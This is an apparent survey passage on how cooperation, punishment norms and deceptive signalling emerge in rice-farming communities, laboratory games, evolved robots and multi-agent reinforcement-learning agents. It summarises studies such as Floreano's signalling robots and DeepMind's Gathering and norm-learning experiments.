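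Growing rice in flooded fields takes about twice as much labour as growing wheat, and farmers have to share water and maintain irrigation channels together. According to the rice theory, which the psychologist Thomas Talhelm and colleagues proposed in 2014, these demands made rice-growing regions more collectivistic, with closer ties and stronger duties to family and friends. The original study tested 1,162 students from 28 Chinese provinces, according to Scientific American. Students from rice provinces were more loyal to friends and less individualistic. They also tended to group objects by relationship (rabbit with carrot) rather than by category (rabbit with cat), a tendency psychologists call holistic thinking.

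Ruan, Xie and Zhang (2014) argued in *Does rice farming shape individualism and innovation?* that the study had a biased sample, measurement error and a poorly specified model. When they corrected these problems, most of the findings disappeared, and other data on collectivism showed no link with rice.

Hu and Yuan (2015) pointed out that Talhelm's team had counted maize and soybeans as wheat. Some of the "wheat provinces", such as Jilin and Liaoning, planted more rice than wheat. Comparing rice with all other crops also implies that maize-growing Latin America and the wheat-growing Middle East should resemble the West, but people there are about as collectivistic as people in China, or more so. Hu and Yuan suggested studying how much labour and cooperation each crop requires instead of the crop itself.

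Northern and southern China differ in many ways besides farming. *The Lineage Theory of the Regional Variation of Individualism/Collectivism in China* notes that the rice theory predicts the strongest collectivism in south-eastern provinces such as Guangdong and Fujian, where a rival theory based on climate and wealth predicts the weakest.

A later natural experiment removed many of these regional differences. In the 1950s, the Chinese government founded two state farms 56 kilometres apart in the northern region of Ningxia, with nearly the same climate and the same administration. One farm could irrigate rice, while the other was too high above the river and grew wheat instead. The government assigned people to the farms with little regard for their background, and over 99 percent of the farmers in the study came from mainly wheat-growing provinces. *People quasi-randomly assigned to farm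 rice are more collectivistic* (Talhelm and Dong, 2024) tested 234 farmers, most of whom had grown up on the farms.

The tests included imaginary business deals with a friend and a stranger who behaved identically. Rice farmers favoured the friend more, by a margin about half the difference between Singapore and the United States in an earlier study. They also drew themselves smaller relative to their family members, a sign of lower individualism, but their drawings of friends showed no significant difference. They also thought more holistically, although this result appeared only after adjustment for differences such as age and the mother's education.

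The study is much stronger than a comparison of provinces, but it has only one farm of each kind. Any other difference between the two farms over 60 years, such as a good or bad local leader, could have produced the same pattern.

The biggest difference in the business task was that rice farmers punished a dishonest stranger more harshly. Talhelm and Dong stress that collectivism does not mean being nice to everybody. Shared labour may teach loyalty to particular people, and an environment that requires close cooperation within a group could leave outsiders no better off, or even worse off.

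Other studies did find more cooperation among people from rice-growing areas. Zhou, Alysandratos and Naef, in *Rice farming and the origins of cooperative behaviour*, recruited first-year university students from two rice-growing and two other provinces for repeated public goods games. Students from rice areas contributed more and were more willing to punish those who gave less than they did. Ge, He and Sarangi (2024), in *Reaping what you sow*, compared people on either side of a natural boundary between farming regions. Those on the rice side more often lent each other money, cared for each other's relatives and helped each other find jobs. Participants in these studies were mostly dealing with fellow students or people they knew, so the results do not conflict with the harsher treatment of strangers.

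### Long and short games in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can assign people to an environment at random, but only briefly. In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand first had 96 people play a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect. Each player earned 4 units per round if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 units in one version of the game and 6 in the other, and the cooperator earned nothing.

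In the first version, each game continued after every round with probability 7/8, so it lasted 8 rounds on average. In the second version, the probability was 1/8. By the reciprocity condition, cooperation could survive in the long games, where defecting gained a player 1 unit but led to an expected later loss of up to 21. It could not survive in the short games, where defecting gained 2 units and the expected later loss was at most about 0.4. Players learned to cooperate in the long games but not in the short ones. Both groups played about 50 rounds, which took less than 20 minutes.

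In the second phase, everyone played the same one-shot games with anonymous partners. People who had played the long games gave away 22.7 percent of their money in the dictator game, while those who had played the short games gave 9.5 percent. As recipients in the trust game, the long-game players returned 33.7 percent and the short-game players 22.1 percent. Income does not explain these differences, because the researchers gave the short-game players a larger starting sum, and those players finished the first phase slightly richer.

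The long games also changed what people expected of others. This could explain why they trusted more, but not why they gave more in the dictator game, where the recipient makes no decision. However, dictators who had just met many cooperative players might have thought that their recipient deserved more. Peysakhovich and Rand therefore repeated the dictator game online with 237 people, whose recipients had taken no part in the first phase. The long-game players still gave more, 27.4 percent compared with 16.5 percent.

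In a second laboratory experiment with 122 people, long-game players also later spent more of their own money to punish selfishness that had not harmed them. They were more likely to agree that most people can be trusted, too. This pattern looks more like a norm than a habit of pressing the cooperative button.

The two versions differed in their payoffs as well as their length, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of meeting the same partner again. No comparison group skipped the first phase, so the long games may have made people more generous, the short games less generous, or both. Peysakhovich and Rand also assigned whole sessions rather than individuals to a version, and the first experiment had only six sessions.

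The effect appeared mainly among people who relied on intuition. The 31 participants who correctly answered three questions with tempting wrong answers showed no significant difference between the two versions. Perhaps they noticed that cooperation no longer benefited them and overrode the habit, though 31 people is a small group. Other experiments have tested the role of intuition by making people decide quickly. This increased cooperation in some experiments and had no effect in others.

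Peysakhovich and Rand review related experiments, not all of which showed a spillover. In one, repeated play did not affect behavior in later one-shot trust games. In another, communication, punishment or repetition raised trust almost entirely by changing expectations, and may have weakened people's own motivation to trust. Experience in highly competitive markets, by contrast, greatly and persistently reduced concern for fairness. The kind of incentive seems to matter, so designers cannot assume that every arrangement that makes people cooperate will also increase their motivation to cooperate.

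### How long the habits last

Peysakhovich and Rand measured the spillover only minutes after the first phase. Two other studies suggest how quickly it fades. In both, people played repeated games in which cooperation was to their advantage, until the researchers changed the rules so that it no longer was. Cooperation dropped sharply at once. People still cooperated more in their first decision under the new rules than in later ones, but cooperation soon settled at a very low level.

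The field evidence shows more durable differences, but most of those people never left the environment they learned in. The sea fishermen, for example, still go out in crews. The rice farm offers a partial test, because a water shortage forces about a third of its farmers to grow other crops each year. Those who had grown no rice that year still resembled their rice-growing neighbours, but a year is a short break, and they still lived on the rice farm.

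Zhou and colleagues' students had probably never depended on a rice harvest, so their own work cannot explain why they cooperated more. Families, schools and neighbours may pass on a norm long after the need that produced it has gone. This does not always happen: in the fishing villages, the women who did not fish had not picked up the fishermen's habits. An agent that learns alone would have no community to reinforce the norms it had learned.

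A habit that fades quickly can still have lasting effects where either cooperation or defection can become stable, as in a long repeated game. People who arrive with a habit of cooperating may start off on good terms, and their partners' responses then give them a reason to continue. In one-shot games with strangers, nothing rewards the habit, and people who keep playing can unlearn it.

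## Evolution experiments with robots and small neural networks

Robots in evolution experiments start without the lifetime of habits that people bring to a laboratory. A small neural network turns each robot's sensor readings into movements, and the robot's genome, a string of numbers, sets the strength of the network's connections. The first genomes are random. The experimenter measures how well each robot performs and copies the genomes of the better robots, with small random changes, to make the next generation. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) reports that robots can evolve collision-free movement, predator and prey strategies, and cooperation within a few hundred generations.

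Unlike a field researcher, the experimenter can set how closely group members are related, what food is available, and whether selection rewards individuals or groups, and can rerun the evolution many times. Most of the evolution takes place in physics simulations, because evolving real robots for hundreds of generations would take far too long.

### Honest and misleading signals

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, put ten robots in an arena three metres square with a food source and a poison source. Both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. Robots gained points for time spent at the food and lost points for time at the poison. They could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. Using the light did not lower a robot's score, but attracting others to the food could,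 because only eight robots fitted around it and they sometimes pushed one another away.

A colony consisted of either ten clones or ten unrelated robots. Selection kept either the best 200 of the 1,000 robots in a population or every robot from the best 20 of its 100 colonies. Each of the four combinations ran for 500 generations in 20 separate populations. The table compares the results with those of populations that evolved without blue lights.

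| | Best individuals reproduce | Best colonies reproduce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Clones** | Honest signals, higher scores | Honest signals, higher scores |
| **Unrelated robots** | Misleading signals, lower scores | Honest signals, higher scores |

When the robots were clones and selection acted on whole colonies, 12 populations evolved to light up near the food and approach blue light. The other eight lit up near the poison, and seven of those avoided blue light. Both codes were honest, but populations that signalled food scored higher, averaging about 260 against 197 for those that signalled poison. No population changed its code in the last 200 generations, since changing only the signal or only the response would have disrupted communication. Conditions that favour honest signalling can therefore still leave agents stuck with the worse of two codes.

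When robots were unrelated and selected individually, they tended to light up far from the food in all 20 populations. In 17 of those populations, robots still approached the light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that early robots flashed at random and crowded around the food, which made blue light a useful guide to it. Once robots followed the light, flashing away from the food drew competitors away from it. Robots' attraction to the light weakened over the last 200 generations, as would be expected if this explanation is correct.

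Deception evolved only when robots were unrelated and were selected on their individual scores. Unrelated robots signalled honestly when they were selected on their colony's score, so honest signalling did not require kinship.

These robots had only 30 connections each, and nothing in them resembled an intention to deceive. *After 150 years of watching* concludes from the experiment that deception in this functional sense needs very little complexity. It argues for comparing agents by how complex their deception is, or how far it carries over to other contexts.

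### Hiding the food

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) studied the unrelated, individually selected robots more closely in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*. In one set of 20 populations, the robots could not control their blue lights, which flashed at random. As robots got better at finding food, they gathered around it, and their lights made it the brightest part of the arena. After the ninth generation, robots reliably headed for blue light.

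In another 20 populations, the robots' genomes controlled the light. The light again revealed the food's location, most strongly in generation 16, but a robot that flashed while feeding attracted rivals. After generation 52, robots flashed much less near the food than near the poison or elsewhere.

The robots never completely stopped signaling where the food was. In the last ten of the 500 generations, 61.5 percent of robots never flashed near the food, but 11.2 percent did so more than half the time. As the light became less informative, robots responded to it less, so flashing attracted fewer rivals and selection against flashing weakened. Even occasional flashes near the food kept the light worth following, because so many robots crowded there. The robots thus mostly withheld information rather than misled one another. If the light had usually led away from the food, selection should have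 removed the attraction to it.

The effect of relatedness also appears in live bacteria. *Conflict of interest and signal interference* describes a selection experiment with bacteria that communicate through chemical signals. Populations with lower relatedness evolved to make less use of a gene involved in producing the signal.

### Hamilton's rule in robots

Hamilton's rule predicts that altruism spreads when relatedness exceeds the ratio of cost to benefit. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, tested this threshold with simulated robots that pushed food items to a white wall. For each item, one output of a robot's network determined whether the robot kept the reward or gave a different reward to the other seven members of its group. By changing the two rewards, the researchers could set the cost and benefit exactly.

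One experiment on food sharing in robots combined five levels of relatedness with five cost-benefit ratios and ran 20 populations for each of the 25 combinations. Each population had 200 groups of eight robots and evolved for 500 generations. Sharing became common whenever relatedness was above the cost-benefit ratio and rare whenever it was below. Where the two were equal, robots shared about half of their food on average, with large differences between populations, as one would expect if selection favoured neither choice.

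The rule held even though the experiment did not meet some of its usual assumptions. Derivations often assume that mutations have small effects, for example, but in over 40 percent of tests a single mutation changed a robot's foraging performance by more than a quarter. The test was easy in other ways, because costs and benefits were additive and robots could become generous through a change in one output.

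Relatedness does less to promote cooperation when partners must coordinate. *To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate* describes simulated hunters that could catch hares alone or stags together. Even when every hunter was paired with a clone, populations that started out hunting hares evolved to cooperate in only 4 of 30 runs.

The available resources also affect whether robots cooperate. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes an earlier experiment in which robots evolved to work together to push heavy objects when there was nothing else to collect. When the researchers added light objects that one robot could push alone, unrelated robots collected those for themselves, while related robots still worked together on the heavy ones.

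Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, tested the effect of a harsher environment without scoring the agents. Up to 2,500 simulated agents ate plants, died when they ran out of energy and could reproduce when they had enough. They could also give some of their energy to a neighbour. The researchers made life harder only for infants, for instance by reducing the energy they got from each plant. Agents fed others more and favoured their own offspring more strongly where being fed did more to lengthen an infant's life.

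Scarcity encouraged helping in this case because it made help more valuable to close relatives, who were usually nearby. When newborns appeared in random places instead of next to their parents, the link between need and feeding weakened. It weakened less when the only change was that parents could not recognise their offspring.

### Why reciprocity failed to evolve

Repeated meetings can also sustain cooperation in mathematical models, but André and Nolfi (2016), in *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, found that robots did not evolve this kind of cooperation. Two robots foraged together and occasionally got stuck. A stuck robot got free five times faster if its partner stopped foraging and stayed beside it. Each robot's network received a signal showing how often its partner had helped.

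After 2,000 generations, unrelated robots in all ten populations foraged well but hardly ever helped. The researchers then rewarded conditional helping directly and bred a robot that helped only helpful partners. When they added about one such robot per generation to evolving populations, reciprocity survived in all 15 runs. Reciprocity could therefore persist in this environment, although it had not evolved there unaided.

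Selfish robots could not easily evolve into efficient reciprocators because the two differed in at least 15 connections. Robots with only some of the changes did badly because they followed their partner and neglected to eat, or bumped into it and could not get away. Robots that could partly reciprocate also got nothing in return while all the others were selfish. So even when future meetings are likely enough for reciprocity to last, agents must be able to acquire it in small steps that each bring some benefit.

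### Cooperation, larger networks and deception

Reciprocity is much easier to evolve when cooperating takes a single decision. In *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012) had neural networks play a repeated prisoner's dilemma or a repeated snowdrift game. In the snowdrift game, two people stuck behind a snowdrift both benefit if either one digs, but each would rather the other did it. Each network received both players' latest payoffs and chose whether to cooperate. Mutations could add or remove neurons for computing and memory, and each extra neuron reduced the network's score. For each game, they ran ten populations of 50 networks for 50,000 generations.

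Strategies resembling tit-for-tat evolved without being programmed, and many took several past rounds into account. In the prisoner's dilemma, selection for larger networks was strongest while cooperation was rising from a low level. In the snowdrift game, it was strongest when cooperation was slightly above the level that one-off meetings would support. A network that always defects needs no memory, but one that meets both cooperators and defectors benefits from telling them apart. The resulting variety of strategies then favoured still more complex ones, as in an autocurriculum.

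However, populations with larger networks cooperated less on average in the prisoner's dilemma, and in the snowdrift game network size and cooperation were almost unrelated. Cooperation also varied more with larger networks, because populations went through cycles. Networks that responded to their partners made cooperation common, then unconditional cooperators spread, and then cheats spread by exploiting them. Some networks cooperated at first and then began to defect. McNally and colleagues suggest that close kinship may hold back intelligence, since relatives can do well by always cooperating.

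Conditional cooperation also rewards cheats that hide what they have done, as the comparison of primate species suggested. The mathematical model in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, by McNally and Jackson (2013), shows when such deception can last. Its players are conditional cooperators, open cheats and deceivers. In the donation game, a cooperator among other cooperators earns 2 points per round. Suppose that cooperators mistakenly help an open cheat one time in five, that deceiving costs 0.2 points, and that a deception succeeds with probability q. A deceiver among cooperators then earns

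3 [q + 0.2 (1 − q)] − 0.2

points, which is more than 2 if q is above 2/3. Deceivers that succeed this often take over, but then there is nobody left to exploit. Open cheats replace them because they do not pay for deception, and cooperation disappears.

Deception can persist if it becomes harder as it becomes more common, perhaps because cooperators learn to recognise it. If q equals the share of cooperators, these numbers give a stable population of half cooperators and half deceivers. Everyone then earns 0.7 points instead of the 2 they would earn without deceivers.

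This model uses three fixed strategies, so it does not show networks discovering deception. McNally and Jackson compared 24 primate species and found that neocortex size had no significant effect on deception once they accounted for cooperation, but they call the comparison only initial support for their idea.

### Larger worlds

In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) at Harvard's Kempner Institute simulated larger worlds than the experiments above, with up to about a million squares and more than 60,000 agents. The agents had no set goal, but they needed water, energy and a building material called biomass to survive and reproduce. Their offspring inherited their networks with random changes.

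In a world with a sea and a beach, agents that wandered inland often could not find their way back to water. They died there and left their biomass behind, so biomass gradually ran out in the sea and built up on land. In every run with a world at least 256 squares on each side, populations with a compass evolved to travel inland, collect the biomass and return. In the smallest worlds, with 64 squares on each side, only two of four populations did so, and three of the four died out.

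Four large worlds, with 512 squares on each side, produced these journeys every time, while 64 small worlds, with 128 squares on each side, did so unreliably, even though the total area and starting number of agents were the same. The starting number of agents made no clear difference in a world of fixed size, because populations soon grew or shrank to what the resources could support. But larger worlds support larger populations, so the experiments cannot fully separate the effect of space from that of population size.

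More complicated geography alone did not help. Agents with a compass always survived on an island, where walking straight east or west leads back to water, but two of four populations died out around a lake, where no such simple rule works. *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) reports that project leader Aaron Walsman does not yet know whether more advanced behaviour requires a huge world or could evolve in a small, well-designed one.

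Agents could attack others and eat the resources the dead left behind. When the researchers halved the damage from an attack, which had previously killed at once, agents attacked less and populations grew. This was the finding closest to a social disposition. The experiments did not test honesty or norms, and the agents could not return favours because they had no memory.

### Whether evolved dispositions last

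Researchers rarely tested these agents outside the environments they evolved in. Floreano and colleagues did transfer evolved controllers from simulation to real robots, which behaved as the simulated ones had. This shows that the behaviour persists when the body changes, but not that it would persist with different partners or incentives.

Placing the robots among unrelated ones would reveal little about their values. Waibel's robots, for example, could not distinguish clones from unrelated robots and did not learn during their lives, so they would have kept sharing with any robot. A better test is to let evolution continue under new conditions. André and Nolfi bred robots that always helped a stuck partner, then let ten populations of them evolve for 1,000 generations with unrelated partners. Helping declined rapidly in all ten. Mitri's robots suggest that a behaviour can last longer when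 it barely reduces fitness, since some of them kept flashing at the food even when few others still responded.

Both results describe how quickly a population changes, not how firmly one agent holds to what it has learned. An agent that learns during its own life might notice that its partners have changed and stop helping at once, or it might keep helping out of habit. The agents were also tiny, with about 10,000 to 25,000 parameters in the Kempner networks and far fewer in most of the robots.

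## Reinforcement learning agents in simulated worlds

Reinforcement learning agents can respond to one another while they learn, whereas most of the evolved robots kept the same network for life, so only their descendants could act differently. In most of the experiments below, each agent sees a small coloured picture of its surroundings and chooses among about eight actions, such as stepping forward, turning or firing a beam. It starts by acting at random.

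Most of this work dates from 2017 to 2022, and much of it comes from the AI company DeepMind. The networks in these studies are tiny by 2026 standards. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that unequal contact between agents, and even unequal learning speed, can change how agents treat one another without any change in their rewards.

### Scarcity and skill

In the game Gathering, Leibo and colleagues varied both how fast apples grew back and how long an agent stayed out of the game after two hits from a rival's beam. After 40 million steps of training, agents shot more when apples were scarcer or absences were longer. When further training changed how often agents fired, it almost always made them fire more.

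An attack takes time to aim, and its only benefit is time alone with the apples. Where apples grew back faster than one agent could eat them, time alone had no value, so agents did not attack each other. Where apples were scarce, agents faced something close to a prisoner's dilemma. Two aggressive agents took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent with an aggressive partner had none.

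The second game, Wolfpack, rewards joint action. Two wolves chase a prey. When either one touches it, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward, with a bonus if both are in range. Wolves hunted together more often when the bonus or the distance was larger. Some found each other first and then hunted, while others found the prey and waited for their partner.

Leibo and colleagues also changed the agents themselves.

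| Change to the agents | Gathering | Wolfpack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Larger network | More attacks | More joint hunting |
| More weight on future rewards | More attacks | More lone hunting |
| More stored experience to learn from | Fewer attacks | More joint hunting |

Network size had opposite effects because larger networks made agents better at the harder task, which was attacking in the apple-collecting game and cooperating in Wolfpack. An agent can collect apples peacefully with little attention to the other agent, but it has to track a moving rival to hit it. In Wolfpack, a lone wolf can ignore its partner, while a joint hunt requires the two to coordinate. The default network had only two layers of 32 units, so a system that could easily learn both behaviors might show no such difference.

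In the repeated donation game, patient agents have a reason to cooperate, because a partner can retaliate in later rounds. In Gathering, however, patient agents attacked more, probably because an attack brings extra apples only after a delay. Patience therefore favours cooperation only if defecting leads to a later penalty.

### Depleting a commons

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, made scarcity depend on how the agents behaved. An empty spot had a 10 percent chance per step of growing an apple if more than four apples remained nearby, a 1 percent chance if one or two remained, and no chance if none did. Agents could use a beam to remove a rival for 25 steps, but this gave neither agent points directly.

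A single agent learned to harvest sustainably. A group of learners went through three phases:

1. For about 900 rounds of play, agents wandered and ate what they found. Apples stayed plentiful, and agents learned not to bother tagging.
2. They then became so good at harvesting that they stripped the map about halfway through each round. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had acted at random.
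3. From about round 1,500, they discovered that tagging a rival left more apples for themselves. Fighting spread, and the harvest recovered to slightly above its original level.

The harvest recovered because tagged agents could not eat, which left fewer agents eating at any moment. When the researchers disabled tagging, groups often exhausted the apples before the round ended. The agents had learned to fight, but someone who looked only at the total harvest might conclude that they had learned restraint.

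The researchers also ran a version in which only one of the twelve agents could tag others. That agent drove the others out of a small territory, kept the apples there growing and collected more than they did, while the rest mostly exhausted the area left to them. It held back because no other agent could take the apples it left. When all agents could tag, inequality grew on maps whose regions had a single entrance. The first agent to learn to exclude others soon lost its lead on a map with equally rich regions, but kept it where one region was richer than the rest. The layout of the land affected both how sustainably agents harvested and how equally the apples were divided, although every agent had the same learning rule.

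### Mixed populations

In the experiments so far, all agents had the same motives. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents different built-in preferences about how to divide rewards. They expressed each division as an angle,

θ = arctan (average reward of the others / own reward)

so an agent that earns as much as the others see on average has an angle of 45°, and an agent that takes everything has an angle of 0°. Each agent then maximised

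U = r − w |θ* − θ|

where r is its own reward, θ* is the angle it prefers and w is the strength of the preference. Selfish agents prefer 0° and altruists 90°.

Groups of five agents, drawn from populations of 30, played Cleanup and a harvesting game called HarvestPatch, in which a patch of apples never grows back once an agent eats its last apple. In both games, an agent could give up 1 point to take 50 from another. The table shows average group returns at the end of training.

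| Population | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All selfish (0°) | 588 | −10 |
| All at 45° | 666 | 1 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 6 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 1,939 |
| All altruistic (90°) | 1,553 | 564 |

Agents in the selfish populations could punish each other heavily at little loss to themselves, but they never used this to protect the apples. They fined each other constantly at first, then learned to stop fining and kept overharvesting. The ability to punish does not produce a norm unless agents also have a reason to punish the behavior the norm is meant to prevent.

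McKee and colleagues conclude that diverse populations learn especially general and successful policies. The group returns support this only weakly. The striking Cleanup result comes from comparing a mixed population averaging 75° with a uniform one at 90°, which differ in average altruism as well as diversity. When both averaged 45°, the mixed populations did slightly better in HarvestPatch, but their returns varied widely, and both kinds earned almost nothing in Cleanup. The uniform altruists shared rewards unequally, with a few agents collecting most of the total.

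Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, varied the moral motives of agents that chose partners for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some agents received extra reward for good overall outcomes, some for following a norm or showing a virtue, and others were selfish or antisocial. Certain kinds of moral agent steered selfish ones towards more cooperation. The designers set the moral agents' values, but the selfish agents learned to cooperate from experience with these partners and could stop if the partners were no longer there.

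A more recent result suggests that differences in learning speed can lead agents to cooperate even when their motives are the same. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), agents gradually adjust how readily they return cooperation and forgive defection. When all agents learned at a rate of 0.2, the population ended in unconditional defection, with payoffs near zero. When each agent had its own rate, drawn from between 0.01 and 0.39 with the same average, the population reached a generous form of tit-for-tat with nearly the best possible payoffs. Agents that learn at different speeds develop different strategies even if they start with the same one, and this variety was enough to change the outcome. However, the agents adjusted simple ready-made strategies and did not have to learn how to cooperate in a complicated world.

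### Partners of uncertain loyalty

Self-play gives an agent little reason to learn reciprocity, because once every copy defects, responding to the partner's choice brings no benefit. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, addressed this by making partners unpredictable. At the start of each game, the program sorted agents into random groups whose members shared rewards to varying degrees. Each agent received noisy information about who shared rewards with whom, and the amount of noise varied. When an agent could not tell from this information who shared its rewards, it had to judge the others by their behavior.

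The first test was a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation earned each player 2 points and mutual defection earned 0. A lone defector earned 4, and its partner lost 2. This is a donation game in which helping takes 2 points from the helper and gives the other player 4, so reciprocity can survive if the probability of another round is above 1/2. That probability was 9/10 in training, but ordinary selfish learners still ended up always defecting. As with the robots that could get stuck, agents may fail to reach a form of cooperation that would last if they found it.

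Baker then tested the agents in the original game, with no shared rewards and no uncertainty. Those trained with random preferences cooperated with copies of themselves, but defected more against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated. They had learned to reciprocate rather than help everyone. When teammates shared rewards equally and everyone knew the teams, reciprocity never appeared. Greater uncertainty made it appear sooner.

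Agents also came to respond to reputation. In groups of three, two agents played at a time while the third watched. In one test, an agent watched a stranger play and then played against it for the first time in the last round. Agents defected more often against strangers they had seen defect. In a harder test, an agent first built a relationship with one partner, then watched that partner play against an agent that always defected, and finally played against both. It cooperated more with its old partner than with the defector, by up to 60 percent in some runs, but far from reliably.

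Baker also reports that agents trained this way formed teams in games where they could gain quickly by betraying a teammate. The most useful finding for a designer may be that training only with trustworthy partners does not prepare an agent for untrustworthy ones. However, the training included shared rewards, so the agents did not develop reciprocity from selfish rewards alone.

### Contact between groups

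Agents that meet their own group more often than others can come to favour it, even if nothing rewards favouritism. In *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior*, Köster, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2025) trained eight red and eight blue agents on a game in which two agents earn more from meeting if they have collected similar resources. Colour had no effect on the reward. Each agent played some games with only its own colour and others with both colours, and the researchers varied the mix.

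The researchers periodically copied an agent, stopped the copy from learning and let it approach either a motionless red agent or a motionless blue one. Agents preferred their own colour. This preference was strongest in agents that had never played with the other colour and weakest in those that had played with it most. It was also weaker when the two colours looked more alike.

Agents that could see those of the other colour across a wall but not interact with them remained as biased as possible. The bias disappeared on a map where most agents could meet only agents of the other colour.

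In a further experiment, each group had one bad partner, which differed from the other members by a single pixel. Meeting it froze both agents for longer than usual. Agents learned to avoid the bad partner in both groups when the extra delay was very long, and in neither when it was short. At intermediate delays, they recognised it better in their own group than in the other. Across 13 runs, groups in which this difference was larger were also more biased overall, which suggests that agents generalised from one bad individual to a whole group they hardly knew.

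These agents had no inherited instinct to favour their own kind and no group identity to defend, so their bias is easier to explain as unfinished learning. They had learned that meeting their own colour brought rewards, but had too little experience with the other colour to learn that meeting it did too. The bias faded as training continued, except in agents that never met the other group. However, the agents could not permanently choose their partners. Köster and colleagues found that even an agent trained with equal contact later met mostly its own colour when the agents around it were biased, so an environment in which agents select their partners might preserve the bias.

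### How a pointless taboo helps

None of the agents described so far learned a norm in the full sense of a shared rule that they also enforce. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) studies how agents learn to enforce and obey an existing rule. Eight agents at a time ate berries worth 4 points each. The pink berries were poisonous, and 100 steps after eating one, an agent began to earn only 1 point per berry. By then it had eaten many other berries, so it was hard to tell which had caused the harm.

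In some populations, eating a pink berry was taboo. An agent that ate one changed colour to the other agents but could not see the change itself. When one agent fired a beam at another, the shooter normally lost 20 points and the target lost 35. If the target was a marked offender, the shooter gained 15 points instead. In a third set of populations, eating a harmless berry was also taboo, which the researchers call a silly rule.

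Without a taboo, agents never learned to avoid the poison. With one, learning followed a regular order:

1. Agents stopped shooting unmarked neighbours, which only lost them points.
2. They got better at catching marked ones, and punishments increased.
3. Eating a taboo berry now usually led to a quick loss, so agents ate fewer of them.
4. Offenders became rare, and punishments declined.

The payoffs explain why enforcement had to come first. Counting only the points for the berry itself, eating a 4-point berry is worth risking a 35-point punishment as long as the chance of being punished is below about 11 percent. Agents faced little risk of punishment until their neighbours learned to aim.

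The silly rule sped up the second step. With two forbidden berries there were more offenders early on, so agents had more practice at punishing. Punishing mostly means chasing and hitting a marked agent, whatever the offence, whereas obeying a rule means learning to recognise a particular berry. The extra practice made punishment faster and more certain, which taught agents to avoid the poison sooner. Later in training, populations with two taboos ate fewer forbidden berries in total than populations with one, although their world contained twice as many.

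The benefit was temporary. The researchers divided training into ten periods and compared total points, including losses from punishment. Populations with the silly rule scored significantly higher in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, but only the differences in the fourth and fifth remained significant after correcting for ten comparisons. Once agents in both conditions had learned the important rule, the silly rule provided little further benefit.

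The evidence for the practice explanation is fairly good but uneven. Among the 15 populations with only the important rule, those that punished more early on spent much less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79). Among the 15 with both rules, the correlation was weaker (−0.39) and could easily be due to chance.

The experiment provides little evidence about where norms come from, because the designers chose the taboos, marked the offenders and rewarded the punishers. The reward removed the usual problem that everyone would rather leave punishing to someone else. The agents also did not need to know which taboo was useful. If the designers had forbidden a nutritious berry and allowed the poisonous one, the same four steps would have taught agents to avoid good food.

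### Learning a norm from other agents' punishments

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, went further by letting the content of the norm emerge during training. They gave agents an incentive to punish in line with their group but did not specify what to punish. Every agent could see every punishment in its group and used these records to train its own classifier, a network that estimates whether the group would punish an agent in a given situation. An agent received a bonus for punishing when its classifier predicted that the group would do so, and a penalty twice as large for punishing when its classifier predicted that the group would not.

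One of the two games had red, green and blue berries, and each colour grew faster as its share of the field increased. Half of the agents got double reward from red berries and the other half from green. Everyone would do better if the group planted a single colour, but agents disagreed about which and preferred eating to planting. An agent took on the colour it had last planted and tended to turn grey when it ate, so the others could spot agents that were not planting.

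Over 20 runs, groups of these agents settled on a dominant colour more often than groups of ordinary learners, and they earned more even after the losses from punishment. They directed their punishments differently in this game but did not punish more often. In the other game, a version of Cleanup in which agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clear, they punished more and again earned more.

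Some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred. If a few agents happened to plant blue early and to shoot those who did not plant, the classifiers learned this pattern, the bonus strengthened it, and the group stayed on blue. Boyd and Richerson's model showed that punishment can sustain almost any rule, and here learning agents arrived at a poor rule by accident and then enforced it.

The same mechanism would teach a harmful norm just as readily, because the bonus depends only on whether an agent punishes as the group has punished before. Vinitsky and colleagues warn that in some games the mechanism might select only harmful or deeply unfair norms. Their experiments suggest how this could happen. They normally stopped training the classifiers after 50 million steps, but when they let training continue, earnings rose quickly and then collapsed. One possible reason is that once most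 agents were cooperating, the remaining stray shots mostly hit cooperators, so the classifiers began to treat cooperation as the offence.

Their other explanation is about how long norms last. When a norm works, nobody breaks it, so the classifier no longer gets examples of the offence and may stop recognising it as one. The offence can then return. Stopping the classifier's training at the right moment prevented this, but the agents then could not revise their definition of an offence if the group had settled on a bad one.

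### Misleading signals

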